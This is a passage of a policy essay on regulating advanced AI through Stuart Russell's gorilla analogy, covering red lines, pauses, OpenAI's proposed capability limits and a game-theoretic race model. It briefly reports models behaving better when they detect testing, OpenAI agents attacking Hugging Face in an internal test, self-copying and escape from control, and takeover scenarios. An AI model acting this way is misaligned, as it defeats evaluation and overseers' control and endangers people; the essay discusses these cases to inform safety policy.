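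Aircraft regulators require that each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Test flights alone couldn't confirm this, because to be 95 per cent confident, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how often the parts fail. If an aircraft can fly with any one of three independent systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Developers can't yet do this for language models because, as Russell told the forum, the models' internal workings are largely impossible to understand.

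Medicines are a more hopeful comparison, since regulators approve some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. They rely on trials, which can miss rare harms. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Regulators accept this risk because they can withdraw a drug after it has harmed some patients. Some AI models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better during the test, which a drug cannot do.

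The other difficulty is specifying what a developer should prove. An aircraft has a fairly narrow job, but people use a general AI system for almost anything, so it can cause harm in almost any way. Russell conceded in 2023 that "safe" was too ill-defined to serve as a requirement. He proposed starting with "red lines", plainly unacceptable behaviours that developers should have to prove their systems will never show. His examples were systems copying themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. Regulators would immediately shut down any system that crossed a line and remove it from the market.

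Under these rules, a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day and defames somebody once in every hundred million would cross a red line ten times a day. If regulators allowed no errors, they would probably have to remove every language model now on sale, which would make Russell's proposal close to a ban on current technology. He might welcome this, since he wants the rules to push developers towards more predictable systems and considers the present method of training intrinsically unsafe.

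In *Russell's Human Compatible*, Robin Hanson argues that Russell makes his demands sound modest when he is really asking AI and related fields to abandon simple fixed objectives, such as minimising travel time, and infer everybody's preferences about everything. The objection is fair if Russell's design has to apply to every program. It has less force if regulators require proof of safety only for very capable systems, since Russell accepts that fixed objectives are fairly harmless in weak ones.

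A rule about release would also miss dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was a release for a regulator to approve. More recently, Russell has made a demand that covers development too, telling NDTV in September 2026 that countries need "cast-iron guarantees" that nobody can even build a system that escapes control.

Models that anyone can download are harder to regulate. In 2023 Russell wanted every copy to register itself and contain code that would let a regulator shut it down, but a user might remove that code. He told ERR that nobody can stop software from spreading, so manufacturers should build safety locks into the chips. That proposal relies on the same physical bottleneck that makes a ban easier to enforce than he expected in 2019.

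### A lower speed or a barrier

Some people in the industry want to slow down. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter about the danger. Russell told NDTV that more than 1,000 researchers had signed it and that they saw an enormous risk for humanity. He rejected the suggestion that such warnings are meant to raise share prices, pointing out that Sam Altman was giving them before OpenAI existed and that Turing gave one in 1951. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, though the people giving them could still be wrong about the risk.

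Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei.

Russell said that just slowing down would be like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that a company can cross only by showing that its system has the necessary safety properties, and he thinks this is what Amodei is really asking for. That reading is generous, because outside evaluators and an agreed pace would not by themselves stop a company whose system failed a test.

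He also undervalues extra time in his comparison. If the cliff is 120 miles away, the slower car takes three hours to reach it instead of two, and somebody could use that hour to build the barrier. Slowing down helps if the machines improve more slowly while safety work continues at full speed, but it achieves little if both slow down.

Trump answered the calls for restraint by saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Russell found both responses disappointing. Zuckerberg's position is easier to defend, since a company can delay an unsafe model without a general agreement. But it leaves each company to judge its own models, and rivals are free to overtake a company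 that delays.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI has since moved closer to Russell's barrier. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what a model does, before crossing each threshold. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

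Altman and Brockman's reason is very close to the gorilla problem, because they treat the gap in intelligence as a danger in itself, whatever the machine's goals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their view that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

Enforcing a limit on the gap requires a way to measure it. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company describes perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

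OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that such scores are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 2²⁶⁰. If one divides the passage into 130 pieces, its perplexity is 2 to the power 260/130, or 4. If the other divides it into 150 pieces, its perplexity is about 3.3. Pachocki also says that perplexity doesn't measure the improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold.

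Outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI also doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. In 2019 Russell thought it very unlikely that corporations would respond to the gorilla problem by ending progress in AI. OpenAI is asking for limits on progress, not an end to it, for much the same reason. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors when it paused some of its own work in September, so it has a commercial reason to want the same rules for everyone.

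### How people use the comparison

These debates often begin with the gorilla comparison. Campanella (2024) used it to open a commentary on managing the risks of AI. Russell discussed it in an interview summarised in Podcasts Distilled's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). The interview also covered regulation and why nobody could simply pull the plug.

The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) asked in its headline whether AI could do to us what humans did when they "stuck gorillas in zoos". This changes the comparison, because zoos keep gorillas on purpose and pay people to look after them. Most gorillas live in forests, where people harm them while pursuing other goals, and Russell fears that kind of indifference much more than captivity.

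Asked what a loss of control would look like, Russell told NDTV in September 2026 that chimpanzees could not explain how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend things like nuclear weapons. He said people might similarly fail to understand what a superintelligent machine could do until it was too late.

If so, a list of red lines can't be enough, because regulators can only list dangers they have thought of. The remark fits better with a ban, or with a proof that a machine will accept correction in every situation. It also makes Russell's warning harder to test, since a critic who finds no plausible route to disaster may simply have failed to imagine it. But Russell himself suggests that AI systems could persuade two countries to fear each other and start a nuclear war, or could control a vast number of robots. These scenarios partly meet Brock's demand for an account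 of how machines would gain power, and people can examine them without relying on a comparison with chimpanzees.

The gorilla comparison does not support any one policy over the others. Yudkowsky and Soares could use it to argue for a ban, and Hinton to argue for machines that care about people. A nationalist could use it to argue for faster development, so that his country would have the strongest machines and other countries would be in the gorillas' position. This assumes that his country could control those machines, which Russell doubts. The comparison is most useful as a reason to ask each of them how people would stay in control.

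### Delay, rivalry and the basis for a law

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if such AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more. But there are more than 8 billion people, so reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save more than 80 million lives on average, enough to justify about 13 years of delay. If a delay merely allowed a less careful developer to build advanced AI first, it could raise the risk of extinction and also postpone the cures.

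Supporters of the 2025 statement think people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence, by building specialised tools for medicine, energy and education. If so, a ban would give up far fewer benefits. However, it would be hard to keep work on these tools separate from work on superintelligence if Russell was right in 2019 about research on tools.

The most common objection to these proposals is rivalry. According to Bove, Russell told AFP that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Governments have a similar problem. Suppose two governments each value winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and holding back together at 60. If either builds superintelligence, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe worth −100 to both. If both build it, each is equally likely to win.

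| One government's choice | Its average payoff if the other holds back | Its average payoff if the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | −100*p* |
| Build | 100 − 200*p* | 50 − 150*p* |

In this model, which assumes that a second project adds no risk, a government always does better to build if the other is building. If the other holds back, building is the better choice only when *p* is below 20 per cent. An agreement could therefore last between governments that both took the danger seriously and could check on each other. A leader who believed the risk was a hoax, as Russell says Trump does, would expect to gain by breaking it.

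Russell cites as a precedent the agreement to phase out CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. He told NDTV that the layer has largely recovered, which is premature, since scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to last until about the 2060s. The treaty has worked well, but phasing out CFCs was easier than stopping superintelligence would be. Companies had substitutes for CFCs, and scientists can detect violations by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they noticed that somebody was illegally producing one of the banned gases, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run would leave no trace in the atmosphere, although the chips and electricity it needs would be hard to hide completely. It could also bring military advantages, which CFCs did not.

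Critics can also say that an analogy is too weak a basis for a law, especially one that could send people to prison for 20 years. The gorilla analogy does not help a judge decide whether a particular program could disempower humanity, or help a regulator choose between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Legislators need evidence about actual machines, and the break-ins of 2026 provide some. That evidence supports rules about isolating agents and reporting incidents much more directly than it supports a permanent ban. The case for a ban also depends on a forecast about systems that do not yet exist, and critics can reasonably question how reliable it is.
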